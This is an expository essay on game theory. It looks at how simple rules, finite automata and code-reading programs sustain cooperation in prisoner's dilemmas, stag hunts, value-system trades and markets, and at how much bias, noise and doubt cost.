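In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player with a larger machine can eventually work out the pattern of an opponent with a smaller one. But a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath, included in Neyman's survey, shows that in the long run this advantage is negligible unless the larger machine's size is roughly exponential in the smaller one's. For example, a player with 100 states can repeat a long, randomly chosen sequence of moves, and an opponent with 10,000 states gains almost nothing. In the prisoner's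 dilemma, any player can guarantee $1 a round with a one-state machine that always defects.

### How the cost of a state can hurt

Neyman's model limits the number of states a machine can have but sets no penalty for using states within that limit. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) instead slightly penalises every state a player maintains, even if the machine never uses it. The game lasts forever, and players care first about their average payoff, preferring the machine with fewer states only when two earn the same. The penalty applies only to running a strategy, and the model leaves out the effort of finding a good one.

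Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate in every round, so neither ever enters its defecting state. A player can delete that state, still earn $3 a round and save its cost. But the player's machine then always cooperates, so the partner can earn $4 a round by always defecting. The player's best reply is to defect too, which leaves both with $1. The threat of defection had kept the partner cooperating, so the player never needed to use the state that would have carried it out. Rubinstein compares the loss of this state to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people do not use regularly.

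Players can avoid the problem by making use of their punishments. Consider a two-state machine that defects in the first round. If the partner defects too, it switches to cooperating and continues for as long as the partner cooperates. If the partner ever defects during that phase, the machine returns to its opening state, and it stays there until the partner defects at the same time. Two copies defect once and then cooperate for ever. The opening works like a password, and a player cannot simply delete it:

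| Strategy against this machine | Number of states | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same machine | 2 | $3.00 |
| Always defect | 1 | $2.50 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | $0.00 |

If each state costs *c* dollars a round, a player keeps the two-state machine as long as 3 − 2*c* is at least 2.5 − *c*, or equivalently, as long as *c* is at most $0.50. The round of defection at the start costs nothing in this model, because a single round does not affect an average over infinitely many. Over ten rounds, it would cost each player $2.

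The outcome now depends on whether players can change machines during the game. After the first round, both machines cooperate for ever and never use the opening state again, so a player would like to drop it. Rubinstein requires each machine to remain optimal at every stage, which rules out permanent mutual cooperation. Players can only defect throughout or take turns exploiting each other. If they alternate evenly, each gets $4 in one round and nothing in the next. Their average of $2 a round is $1 more than they would get from mutual defection and $1 less than from full cooperation. Taking turns remains possible because the players keep using both states. The state in which a player defects to take its turn also lets it punish a partner who refuses to cooperate.

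*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies players who choose a machine once, at the start, and lets their preferences depend on payoffs and complexity in more general ways. It shows that a player never needs more states than its opponent to get the best possible average payoff. If players prefer machines with fewer states, the machines in equilibrium must therefore be the same size. Mutual cooperation after an opening phase can be an equilibrium in this model.

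Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, ask how high the cost can go before each kind of equilibrium disappears. For the $1-or-$3 game, their formulas give these results:

| Cost per state, per round | Equilibria that remain |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nearly any division of the payoffs that gives each player at least $1 |
| Up to $0.50 | Mutual cooperation after an opening phase, if players choose once; taking turns, even if they can change machines |
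| $0.50 to $2 | No mutual cooperation; perhaps only mutual defection |
| Above $2 | Only mutual defection |

Any positive cost removes some equilibria, because there are then only finitely many machines a player can afford to use. The "perhaps" marks a conjecture, which Muhammad and Joseph checked by computer only for machines with up to three states. The thresholds also depend on the temptation to defect. If a lone defector got $5 instead of $4, a player who always defected against the password machine would average $3, the same as a cooperator, while using one fewer state. Cooperation would then require at least two opening rounds of defection and would survive only up to a cost of about $0.33.

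The economist David Cooper reached a more favourable result in 1996. Muhammad and Joseph explain that he also subtracted a cost for each state from the average payoff, but studied a population in which successful strategies spread. If the cost is small enough, the population can settle close to any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, in the sense that no rare newcomer does better. This contradicts neither Rubinstein's theorem nor an earlier evolutionary model by Binmore and Samuelson, in which players care about states only to break ties and only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stable. The models make different assumptions:

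| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Known last round, unlimited states | Defection throughout |
| Known last round, a limit on states, no cost below the limit | Near-full cooperation is possible (Neyman) |
| No last round, states break ties, players can change machines at any time | Defection or taking turns (Rubinstein) |
| No last round, costly states, players choose once | Cooperation after an opening phase is possible (Rubinstein and Abreu; Muhammad and Joseph) |
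| No last round, states and the links between them both break ties | Defection throughout (Banks and Sundaram) |
| Evolving population, states break ties | Only the highest total payoff is stable (Binmore and Samuelson) |
| Evolving population, a small cost for each state | Anything from defection to cooperation can be stable (Cooper) |

Whether cooperation survives a penalty on complexity can depend on how complexity is measured. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, Ho simulated the evolution of such machines, starting from a population that mostly defected. Cooperation emerged, but it broke down when Ho penalised machines for their size. A penalty for changing states often did no harm. This makes sense for a strategy like tit-for-tat, which never changes state while both sides cooperate and so incurs no penalty for a punishment it doesn't use. For real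 agents, the result depends on whether keeping a punishment ready takes more resources than carrying it out. A person can remember "stop helping people who cheat" with almost no effort, while a firm that keeps lawyers on salary in case of a breach pays for them every year.

### Programs that read each other's code

Tit-for-tat needs repeated rounds because a player learns about a partner only from past behaviour. Players who meet once could still cooperate conditionally if each could inspect the other's decision procedure. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Program games can model AI systems with published code and, more loosely, institutions with published rules.

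The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets $3, and neither could get more than $1 by switching to a different program. Programs of this type can also enforce unequal bargains. For example, if one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates, the first gets $3.40 on average and the second gets $1.80. Both still get more than the $1 they would each get if both defected.

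Checking whether an opponent's program is an exact copy takes almost no computation, but an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Other superficial tests can be worse because opponents can exploit them. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

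A more robust program would test what the other program does. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but if both players do this, each program keeps simulating the other and neither halts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with one extra line that makes the program cooperate with a small probability *e*, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent and copies its move.

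Against itself, this program produces a chain of simulations in which each level has a probability *e* of being the last. The last level cooperates, the level above copies it, and so on up to the real program, which always cooperates. The probability that the chain has exactly *n* levels is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> × *e*,

so the average number of levels is 1/*e*. With *e* = 5%, each program runs 20 levels on average, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100.

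Against a program that always defects, the simulating program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise defects, so it averages 1 − *e* dollars and the defector averages 1 + 3*e*. With *e* = 5%, that is $0.95 and $1.15, compared with $1 each if both had defected. The defector would have earned $3 by always cooperating. More generally, a player who raises its own probability of cooperating by one percentage point gives up $0.01 and raises the simulating program's probability of cooperating by 1 − *e* points, each worth $0.03. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply as long as 3(1 − *e*) is at least 1, or *e* is at most 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound.

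The case for cooperating is also less controversial here than in Hofstadter's game, because the code that a player submits determines what the simulating program does. Even a causal decision theorist therefore has reason to submit a cooperative program.

A player who chooses *e* has to trade computation against exposure to defectors. Suppose that a fraction *f* of opponents always defect, the rest use the simulating program, and each level of simulation costs *k* dollars. If we ignore the single simulation that a defector requires, the player's expected loss is

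*f* × *e* + (1 − *f*) × *k*/*e*,

which is lowest when *e* = √((1 − *f*)*k*/*f*). If 10% of opponents defect and each level costs a hundredth of a cent, the best *e* is 3%. The program then runs about 33 levels against a copy, and the expected loss is 0.6 cents a game. Much of that computation is repetitive. Oesterheld points out to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise in advance that every chain will end in cooperation and skip the simulations.

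*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that, instead of simulating the opponent, cooperate if they can prove that it will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although the method seems as circular as mutual simulation. This follows from Löb's theorem, which resembles the lemma that Critch used. The theorem says that if one can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true", one can prove *x* itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length also works, if the limit is high enough.

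Proof-based programs never cooperate with a defector, but they need opponents that they can prove things about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) observes that it may be impossible to prove things about something like a large neural network, while a simulation only has to run it. Players don't all have to choose the same approach. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that the simulating program and several proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, though none of them cooperates with the copy-checker.

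The note includes one exception, a program called PrudentBot. It also checks that its opponent would punish a defector, so that it can take advantage of programs that cooperate unconditionally. The simulating program punishes defectors only with probability 1 − *e*. If *e* is 5% and PrudentBot requires a 99% chance of punishment, PrudentBot defects. A low *e* therefore also helps the simulating program get stricter partners to cooperate.

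The simulating program always cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and gets $3 when it could have had $4. Filan finds this "pretty sad", and points out that most things in an agent's surroundings are not strategic and would not respond to its generosity. Oesterheld is less sure that it is a mistake, because the opponent's designer might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that first checks how others treat unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the cooperator cannot tell whether it is in the real game or in such a check.

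The method is much harder to apply with three or more players. A program that simulates two opponents starts up to two new simulations, each of which may start two more. With *e* = 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 others on average, so the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every program at each earlier round by passing on shortened versions of the sequence, which make the counts smaller each time, so the simulations end.

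With three players and a count of ten, running every simulation afresh takes about a million program runs, but a program that saves each result needs only about 30. If players share random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, provided that each player does strictly better than the worst payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve everything that copy-checking can. This gap largely closes when utilities are additively separable, the same condition that let distant cooperators act independently.

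### Limited reasoning in a stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, players need some way to make defection worse for them than cooperating. In a stag hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is trust. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hunting hares, which each can catch alone. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets *S*, which is negative, and the other gets *T*, which in the usual game is at least 0 but less than 1.

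In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) ask whether evolution would favour careful reasoners or crude ones in such a game. They change the payoffs so that *T* is lower than *S*, assuming that early humans cared so much about their reputations that they would rather be cheated than cheat. A hunter who believes the partner will cooperate with probability *x* can then reason in two ways.

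An expected-utility maximiser calculates the average payoff of each option and cooperates if *x* is greater than

|*S*| / (1 + |*S*| + |*T*|).

With *S* = −1 and *T* = −1.5, this threshold is about 29%. If two such players both start below it, they become more pessimistic until they always defect.

The cruder player imagines one outcome for each option and picks whichever turns out better. It defects only if both imagined partners defect, which has a probability of (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. It therefore cooperates with probability

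1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = *x*(2 − *x*),

which is higher than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. A player who expects cooperation 10% of the time cooperates 19% of the time. A partner who comes to expect 19% cooperates 34% of the time, and so on. Two one-sample players end up cooperating from any starting point except certainty that the other will defect.

Bairagya and Chakraborty then average the payoffs over all starting beliefs and let the two types compete. Expected-utility maximisers cannot invade a population of one-sample players anywhere in the range of payoffs considered, and in most of that range one-sample players can invade a population of maximisers. This advantage can disappear when players imagine two outcomes for each option instead of one. These players can settle on either cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs and their starting beliefs.

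The result relies heavily on the altered payoffs. In the usual stag hunt, a one-sample player who imagines that its partner won't cooperate always prefers the hare, because hunting the stag alone gives *S*, the worst payoff. The player therefore cooperates with probability exactly *x*, and nothing pushes beliefs upwards. The model also assumes that players know each other's type and way of reasoning, that they respond to average beliefs, and that beliefs settle before natural selection acts. It leaves out any penalty for extra thinking, which would favour the one-sample players further. The model shows that crude reasoning can be an advantage when its errors happen to favour cooperation. It does not show that human cooperation arose this way, because Bairagya and Chakraborty offer no evidence that early hunters had the altered payoffs.

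## How errors in a rule reduce the gains from trade

The one-sample hunters benefited from their errors because those errors pushed them towards cooperating, which both needed. In most exchanges an agent can also help too much, by giving up something that matters more to itself than to the recipient. Helping too little or too much wastes some of the gains from trade. The loss depends on which trades go wrong, and a simple made-up example is enough to calculate it.

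### Favouring oneself

Two agents take turns choosing whether to give up 1 unit of utility to benefit the other by *r* units, where *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. Both face the same mix of choices, so the obvious compromise is to count their utilities equally, which means each should help whenever *r* is more than 1. *r* is more than 1 in two thirds of choices, and helping in those choices produces an average net gain of 1 unit, so the pair gains an average of 2/3 of a unit per choice.

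Now let each agent count its own utility *w* times as much as the other's. It helps only if *r* is more than *w*, and the pair misses every trade with *r* between 1 and *w*. Those trades make up (*w* − 1)/3 of all choices and would have gained (*w* − 1)/2 units each on average, so the pair loses (*w* − 1)<sup>2</sup>/6 units per choice. As a share of the 2/3 that was available, the loss is

((*w* − 1)/2)<sup>2</sup>.

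Agents who give themselves a weight of *w* = 1.5 relative to others lose 6.25% of the gains from trade, and agents with *w* = 2 lose 25%. At *w* = 3 they never help and lose all the gains. Small biases rule out only trades that were barely worth making, such as Oesterheld's example of giving up *x* so that the other gets slightly more than *x*. Missing these trades loses little if most of the gains come from better ones.

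If *r* can be anything from 0 to *R*, the share lost becomes ((*w* − 1)/(*R* − 1))<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Largest possible benefit, *R* | *w* = 1.1 | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% |

Being fairly selfish loses agents a smaller share of the gains from trade when they can do each other very large favours than when their best trades are barely worthwhile. With benefits of up to 100, a rule that demands a tenfold benefit before helping loses only 0.8% of the gains. That figure depends on large benefits being as common as small ones. In the earlier example with benefits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where small benefits were more common, the same rule lost 11 of the 57 available units, or 19%.

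### Misjudging what help is worth

An impartial agent can still get *r* wrong. Suppose benefits again range from 0 to 3, and the agents weigh each other's utility equally but misjudge *r* by 0.5, with an equal chance of being too high or too low.

An agent that overestimates *r* helps whenever the true value is above 0.5. It therefore makes trades with *r* between 0.5 and 1, which lose more than they gain. These trades make up one sixth of all choices and lose 0.25 units each on average. That is 1/24 of a unit per choice, or 6.25% of the available gains. An agent that underestimates *r* misses the trades between 1 and 1.5 and also loses 6.25%. Unbiased errors of this size therefore reduce the gains by as much as counting oneself one and a half times.

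The example supports Gloor's hope, in the CLR post on cooperation heuristics, that impartial people's mistakes will even out between value systems, but the total still falls. These are the average gains when each agent makes one choice:

| Errors | First agent gains | Second agent gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| First always overestimates, second always underestimates | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
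| Each overestimates and underestimates equally often | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

When the errors are one-sided, the first agent loses more than half of its gains and the second gets more than its share. Balanced errors give neither agent an advantage, but the pair is no better off, because one agent's wasteful gift doesn't make up for another's missed opportunity.

The losses from bias and noise also add up. Suppose the agents count themselves one and a half times and also misjudge *r* by 0.5. An overestimate cancels the bias, so they help when *r* is above 1 and lose nothing. An underestimate adds to the bias, so they help only when *r* is above 2 and lose 25%. The average loss is 12.5%, the sum of the two separate losses. The same rule applied to Alice and Bob's estimates from past deals, where squared bias was added to variance, which measures noise. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes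 the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein: "The different errors add up; they do not cancel out."

The rule needs a true value to measure errors against, so Kahneman and his co-authors do not apply it to evaluative judgements, such as how much a stranger's goals ought to count. In the example, the agents have agreed to count both of them equally, so their errors can be measured against equal weights. Cooperators who haven't settled on their weights cannot measure their bias.

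Agents with distant partners never find out how much good their help did, but they can still measure the noise in their estimates. According to Hai-Jew, this requires several judgements of the same case but not the right answer. Several agents could therefore estimate the same benefit independently and compare their answers. If they then average two independent estimates, each wrong by 0.5 in a random direction, the errors cancel half the time and the expected loss falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that they all share.

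A margin in the rule can also protect against noise when good opportunities are rare. When *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, a margin adds a bias without removing any error. But suppose that 90% of choices offer a benefit of 0.75 and 10% offer 1.25, and that agents again misjudge by 0.5. Perfect judgement would gain 0.025 units per choice. An agent that helps whenever the benefit looks greater than 1 takes half of the bad trades by mistake and loses 0.1 units per choice, four times what it could have gained. An agent that helps only when the benefit looks greater than 1.5 takes only the good trades it has overestimated, and gains 0.0125 units per choice.

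The example also shows that an agent that helps too rarely can lose all the gains from trade but no more, while an agent that helps too readily can leave the pair worse off than if they had never cooperated.

### Terms that do not fit the parties

Treutlein's Alice and Bob have 10 and 5 units of resources. Because their positions are asymmetric, a rule that treats them alike may work badly for them. Under the rule "each gives the other 10%", Alice gives up 1 unit and receives half a unit, so she ends up with 9.5, less than the 10 she would have without a deal. Bob's utility rises from 3.16 to √2 + √9, or about 4.41.

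Changing the percentage would not help. If both give a share *q* of their budgets, Alice ends up with 10 − 5*q*, which is below 10 for every positive *q*. Exchanging equal amounts would not help much either, because Alice gets back exactly what she gave and Bob takes the entire gain.

The 10% rule divides the gains badly and also wastes some of them. If Alice and Bob each spent 2.44 units on Bob, he would still get 4.41, but Alice would have 10.13, which is 0.63 more than she has under the rule.

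The rule "each spends 2 on Bob" is much better, provided that both follow it. With the original budgets, the possible mismatches are:

| What they do | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Both follow "each spends 2 on Bob" | 11.00 | 4.00 |
| Alice follows it, Bob keeps everything | 8.00 | 5.16 |
| Bob follows it, Alice keeps everything | 13.00 | 2.00 |
| Each follows the split that favours itself | 11.25 | 3.82 |

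In the last row, Alice and Bob disagree about what is fair. Among the efficient deals that leave neither party worse off, Alice does best when each spends 1.25 on Bob, and Bob does best when each spends 2.5 on him. If each carries out their own part of the deal they prefer, Alice spends 1.25 on Bob, and Bob spends 2.5 on himself and 2.5 on her. Both still gain, and they end up only 0.06 and 0.03 units short of the Nash bargaining solution.

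Alice and Bob would get the same result if each mistakenly followed the split that favours the other. Alice would then spend 2.5 on Bob, and Bob would spend 1.25 on himself. Alice's utility depends only on the sum of these two amounts, and Bob's does not change if the amounts are swapped.

For this pair, agreeing to cooperate at all matters far more than agreeing on the exact terms. One reason is that each can act without accepting the other's terms. Negotiators who insisted on the same two deals would demand 12.5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob, which no plan can provide, and might end up with no deal. Another reason is the shape of the set of options. In Treutlein's other example, where two agents can exchange utility at a constant rate, a mismatch between two efficient plans left one agent worse off than without cooperation.

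### Plans that need everyone to get it right

Alice's and Bob's contributions are additive, so one party's mistake does not change the value of the other's contribution. Oesterheld warns that when the value of one party's contribution does depend on what the other does, a perfect plan can be catastrophic if somebody fails to follow it.

In the donation game, errors reduce the gains only in proportion to how often they occur. If each of the 20 players means to send C but sends D by mistake 10% of the time, the expected payoff is 19 × 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $5 = $34.70. The gain over universal defection falls from $33 to $29.70, a 10% reduction.

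In one game, exactly five of 20 people must reply to a letter, and randomising succeeds about 20% of the time. Oesterheld adds a version in which each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before turning the letters over, everyone can settle on the most obvious plan, that numbers 1 to 5 reply. If they all choose this plan, they are certain to win.

One person who forgets to reply, or replies out of turn, ruins the plan unless somebody else makes the opposite mistake. If each person has a 1% chance of error, the group wins about 82% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it wins about 25% of the time, hardly better than if everyone had ignored the numbers and randomised. A rule for bounded agents should therefore avoid relying on precise coordination where possible, even if the precise plan would do better without errors.

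### Doubt about partners

Even a rule with none of these faults can fail if the agent is wrong about who its partners are. Treutlein models this with a very large number of agents in separate parts of the universe, who belong to two types with different values. Each agent has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' goals, and spending *s* on a goal produces √*s* units of utility for that type. Each agent believes that any other agent shares its type with probability *p*. Because there are so many agents, the utility an agent produces for itself hardly affects its total, which depends almost entirely on the average it can expect from each of the others.

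Suppose every agent produces *x* units for its own type and *y* for the other. The resources needed are *x*<sup>2</sup> and *y*<sup>2</sup>, which have to add up to 1. An agent then expects

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

from each of the others. Without cooperation, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so it expects *p*. As the agents increase *y* from zero, each small increase costs *y*/*x* times as much in *x*. It is worthwhile until that ratio reaches (1 − *p*)/*p*. The agents should therefore choose *x* and *y* in the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, which gives each an expected √(*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>). Since *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> is the same as 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), the proportional gain from cooperating is

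√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))/*p* − 1.

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the probability that another agent has different values, but it cuts the gain to about an eighth, from 41% to 5.4%. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", after an observation by Stuart Armstrong, because help from the other type is less likely to arrive and both types respond by giving less. Each type spends half of its resources on the other type's goals at *p* = 0.5, and 10% at *p* = 0.75.

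Giving less is the right response to doubt, and a rule that ignores the doubt can do real damage. Here is what several fixed rules would achieve in the same model, compared with no cooperation:

| Share of resources spent on the other type | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share for that *p* | +41% | +5.4% | +0.6% | +0.005% |
| Half | +41% | −5.7% | −21% | −29% |
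| 10% | +26% | +5.4% | −1.6% | −4.8% |
| 1% | +9.5% | +2.8% | +0.6% | −0.4% |

Splitting everything equally is ideal at *p* = 0.5 but worse than not cooperating once *p* passes about 0.71. The 1% rule is far from ideal at *p* = 0.5, but it is beneficial at any *p* up to about 0.95 and does little harm beyond that. It works because an agent that spends everything on its own goals loses very little by moving the first few resources elsewhere. Spending 1% on the other type lowers what the agent produces for its own type from 1 to 0.995 and produces 0.1 for the other. Treutlein credits the economist Robin Hanson with the general idea, "marginal charity".

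The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount of utility. If each agent has *R* units of resources and spending *s* on a goal produces log *s*, the best plan is to spend a share *p* on one's own type and 1 − *p* on the other. At *p* = 0.75, each then spends 25% on the other type instead of the 10% that was best with square-root returns. The proportional gain, where log is the natural logarithm, is

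[*p* log(*pR*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)*R*)]/(*p* log *R*) − 1,

as long as each goal receives at least one unit.

| Returns | *p* = 0.5, best split | *p* = 0.75, best split | *p* = 0.75, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | +41% | +5.4% | −5.7% |
| Logarithmic, 100 units each | +70% | +17% | +13% |
| Logarithmic, a billion units each | +93% | +30% | +29% |

When returns are logarithmic and budgets are large, the gains shrink more slowly as doubt grows, and an agent loses almost nothing by continuing to split equally. Treutlein connects this case with what Drexler calls "Paretotopia", where securing the gains from cooperation at all matters vastly more than getting a larger share of them.

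Percentages of utility are hard to interpret, so it may be clearer to measure the gains by how much larger everyone's budget would have to be for them to do as well without cooperating. At *p* = 0.75, budgets would have to be 11% larger with square-root returns, and more than twice as large with logarithmic returns and 100 units. A simple rule is therefore safest where returns diminish fast, and an agent may be able to tell whether they do even if it has only a vague idea of *p*.

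Doubt about other agents' reasoning has the same effect as doubt about their values. Suppose an agent thinks the two types are equally common and expects that, if it cooperates, everyone of its own type will too, but only a third of the other type will. It is then three times as likely to meet a cooperator of its own type as one of the other type, so it should act as if *p* were 0.75. If it were equally doubtful about both types, its best split would not change, because the loss from cooperating would fall along with the gain.

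Finnveden's rough minimum is that a choice gives 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. At that level, an agent with square-root returns should spend about 1% of its resources on the other type, and it gains about 0.5%. When the evidence is this weak, evidential cooperation is worth much effort only if returns diminish rapidly or differences in ability are very large.

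A value system can gain from trade even if it is rare. In another of Treutlein's examples, three quarters of agents are of one type, and all agents know this. With square-root returns and a Nash bargaining solution that weights each type by how common it is, the common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. In the earlier case, the gains fell because each type thought its own values were the common ones.

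All these calculations assume that agents start from the same probabilities, which then differ only because each agent knows its own type. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis. The model also leaves out uncertainty about which compromise the other agents will choose.

### Value systems that a good total leaves behind

Some value systems can lose even if cooperators have the weights right, judge every project accurately and never take an action that lowers the weighted total. Gloor points out in the CLR post that if people keep choosing projects that are merely positive for the compromise when better ones are available, the losses may fall predictably on the same few value systems.

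Take three value systems, A, B and C, with equal weights and equally many supporters. A popular project gives A and B 3 units each and costs C 1 unit, compared with no cooperation, so it raises the total by 5. C is hard to help, but in one choice out of five the cooperator happens to be well placed to give it 10 units. The average results per choice depend on how often cooperators notice those opportunities:

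| What cooperators do | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every opportunity to help C | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Notice half of the opportunities | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Always choose the popular project | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

Always choosing the popular project keeps five sixths of the total but turns C's gain into a loss. C gains only if cooperators notice at least 45% of the opportunities to help it.

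A and B also have reason to care about this. If C's supporters see that they will lose, they have no reason to take part. Without them, A and B receive help from only two thirds of the original cooperators, so their gains fall from 3 units to 2, less than the 2.4 they would get under the rule that served everyone.

Raising C's weight, as the last step of Gloor's ideal procedure does, helps only if the agent also compares the popular project with its other options, including the rare one that would help C. If C counts double, the popular project still totals 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, so an agent that accepts any project with a positive total will keep choosing it.

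Errors of this kind also cast doubt on Gloor's hope about unbiased mistakes. The cooperators in the example overlook C because finding a chance to help it takes more research than joining a project everyone already knows about, not because they have anything against it. Honest agents who save effort in the same way will all make the same mistake, so it will not average out however many of them there are.

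For this reason, Gloor is wary of saying that a particular project "is good" from the standpoint of the compromise. People who hear this may take up the project without checking whether they could do something better. Gloor thinks it is often safer to praise the heuristic that led someone to a project. C's supporters can welcome news of the popular project if the person behind it first looked for a chance to help C and found none, because people who choose that way will help C when they find a chance.

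## What simple rules lose in experiments, negotiations and markets

An agent using a crude rule can still do well if its environment corrects its errors. A market can correct most of them, but two people haggling over a car get less correction, and agents who can't communicate get none.

### Random bids in a market

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and a sale takes place when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that no program could buy for more than the goods were worth to it or sell for less than they cost it. That restriction was enough for the programs to achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

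A small example suggests why. Suppose a buyer values a good at $80 and it costs a seller $40. In each round, the buyer bids a random amount from $0 to $80, and the seller asks for a random amount from $40 to $100. The bid covers the seller's price in one round in six, but the chance of a sale within 20 rounds is 97%. In a second version, there is another buyer, who values the good at $60, and the higher bid wins if it covers the seller's price. If the rounds continue until there is a sale, the buyer who values the good more gets it 81% of the time, and the average gain is about $36 out of a possible $40. Choosing the buyer by lottery would gain an average of $30.

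The restriction rules out every trade that would leave a pair worse off than if they had never cooperated. The programs can still miss a good trade or sell to the wrong buyer, but repeated bidding and competition correct most of these errors.

Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces their results but finds that these depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

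The success of random bidding is no reason to expect a careless rule to work for superrational cooperators in distant places, because they lack a market's structure. Nobody can refuse unwanted help, make a second offer or outbid a recipient who needs the help less. The bidding programs also had exact figures for what each good was worth to them, while a distant cooperator has to guess what its help is worth to somebody else.

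### Two traders with private values

With only one buyer and one seller, there is no competition, and each has a reason to hide what the good is worth to them. A buyer who would pay $80 may get a lower price by claiming they would pay at most $50.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this generally makes full efficiency impossible. As Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, no procedure can simultaneously produce a sale whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, make honesty each side's best policy, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without an outside subsidy.

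Suppose a buyer's value *b* and a seller's value *s* for a good are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they trade whenever *b* is above *s*, the average gain is $16.67. A procedure could keep both honest by charging the buyer *s* and paying the seller *b*, since neither could then improve their price by lying. But it would pay out *b* − *s* more than it collects at every sale, so it would need an average subsidy of $16.67, equal to the entire gain. An entry fee couldn't recover this, because a buyer who values the good at $0 would refuse to pay it.

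Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best that traders can do without a subsidy. Once the procedure has given both sides enough to keep them honest, a sale in this example adds

2(*b* − *s*) − 100

dollars to its budget on average. Sales with a gap of less than $50 between the two values therefore drain the budget, and sales with a larger gap replenish it. If the traders make every sale with a positive gap, the budget ends up $16.67 short. If they give up the sales with a gap below $25, it balances exactly. The average gain is then $14.06, or 84% of what full efficiency would give.

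A posted price is much simpler. Someone sets a price in advance, and the sale goes ahead if both sides accept it. Neither side can change the price, so neither has a reason to lie. In the example, the best price is $50, which yields an average gain of $12.50, or 75% of the possible gain. A $50 price prevents some good trades, such as one between a seller who values the good at $10 and a buyer who values it at $40.

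*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) credits McAfee with proving that a posted price can secure at least half of the gains from trade for certain distributions of values. According to Liu and colleagues, it is enough that the buyer's median value is above the seller's. If the price *p* is between the two medians, each side accepts it at least half the time. The potential gain is at most the amount by which the buyer's value *b* exceeds *p* plus the amount by which the seller's value *s* falls below *p*. The price secures each amount whenever the other side also accepts, so on average it secures at least half of the potential gain.

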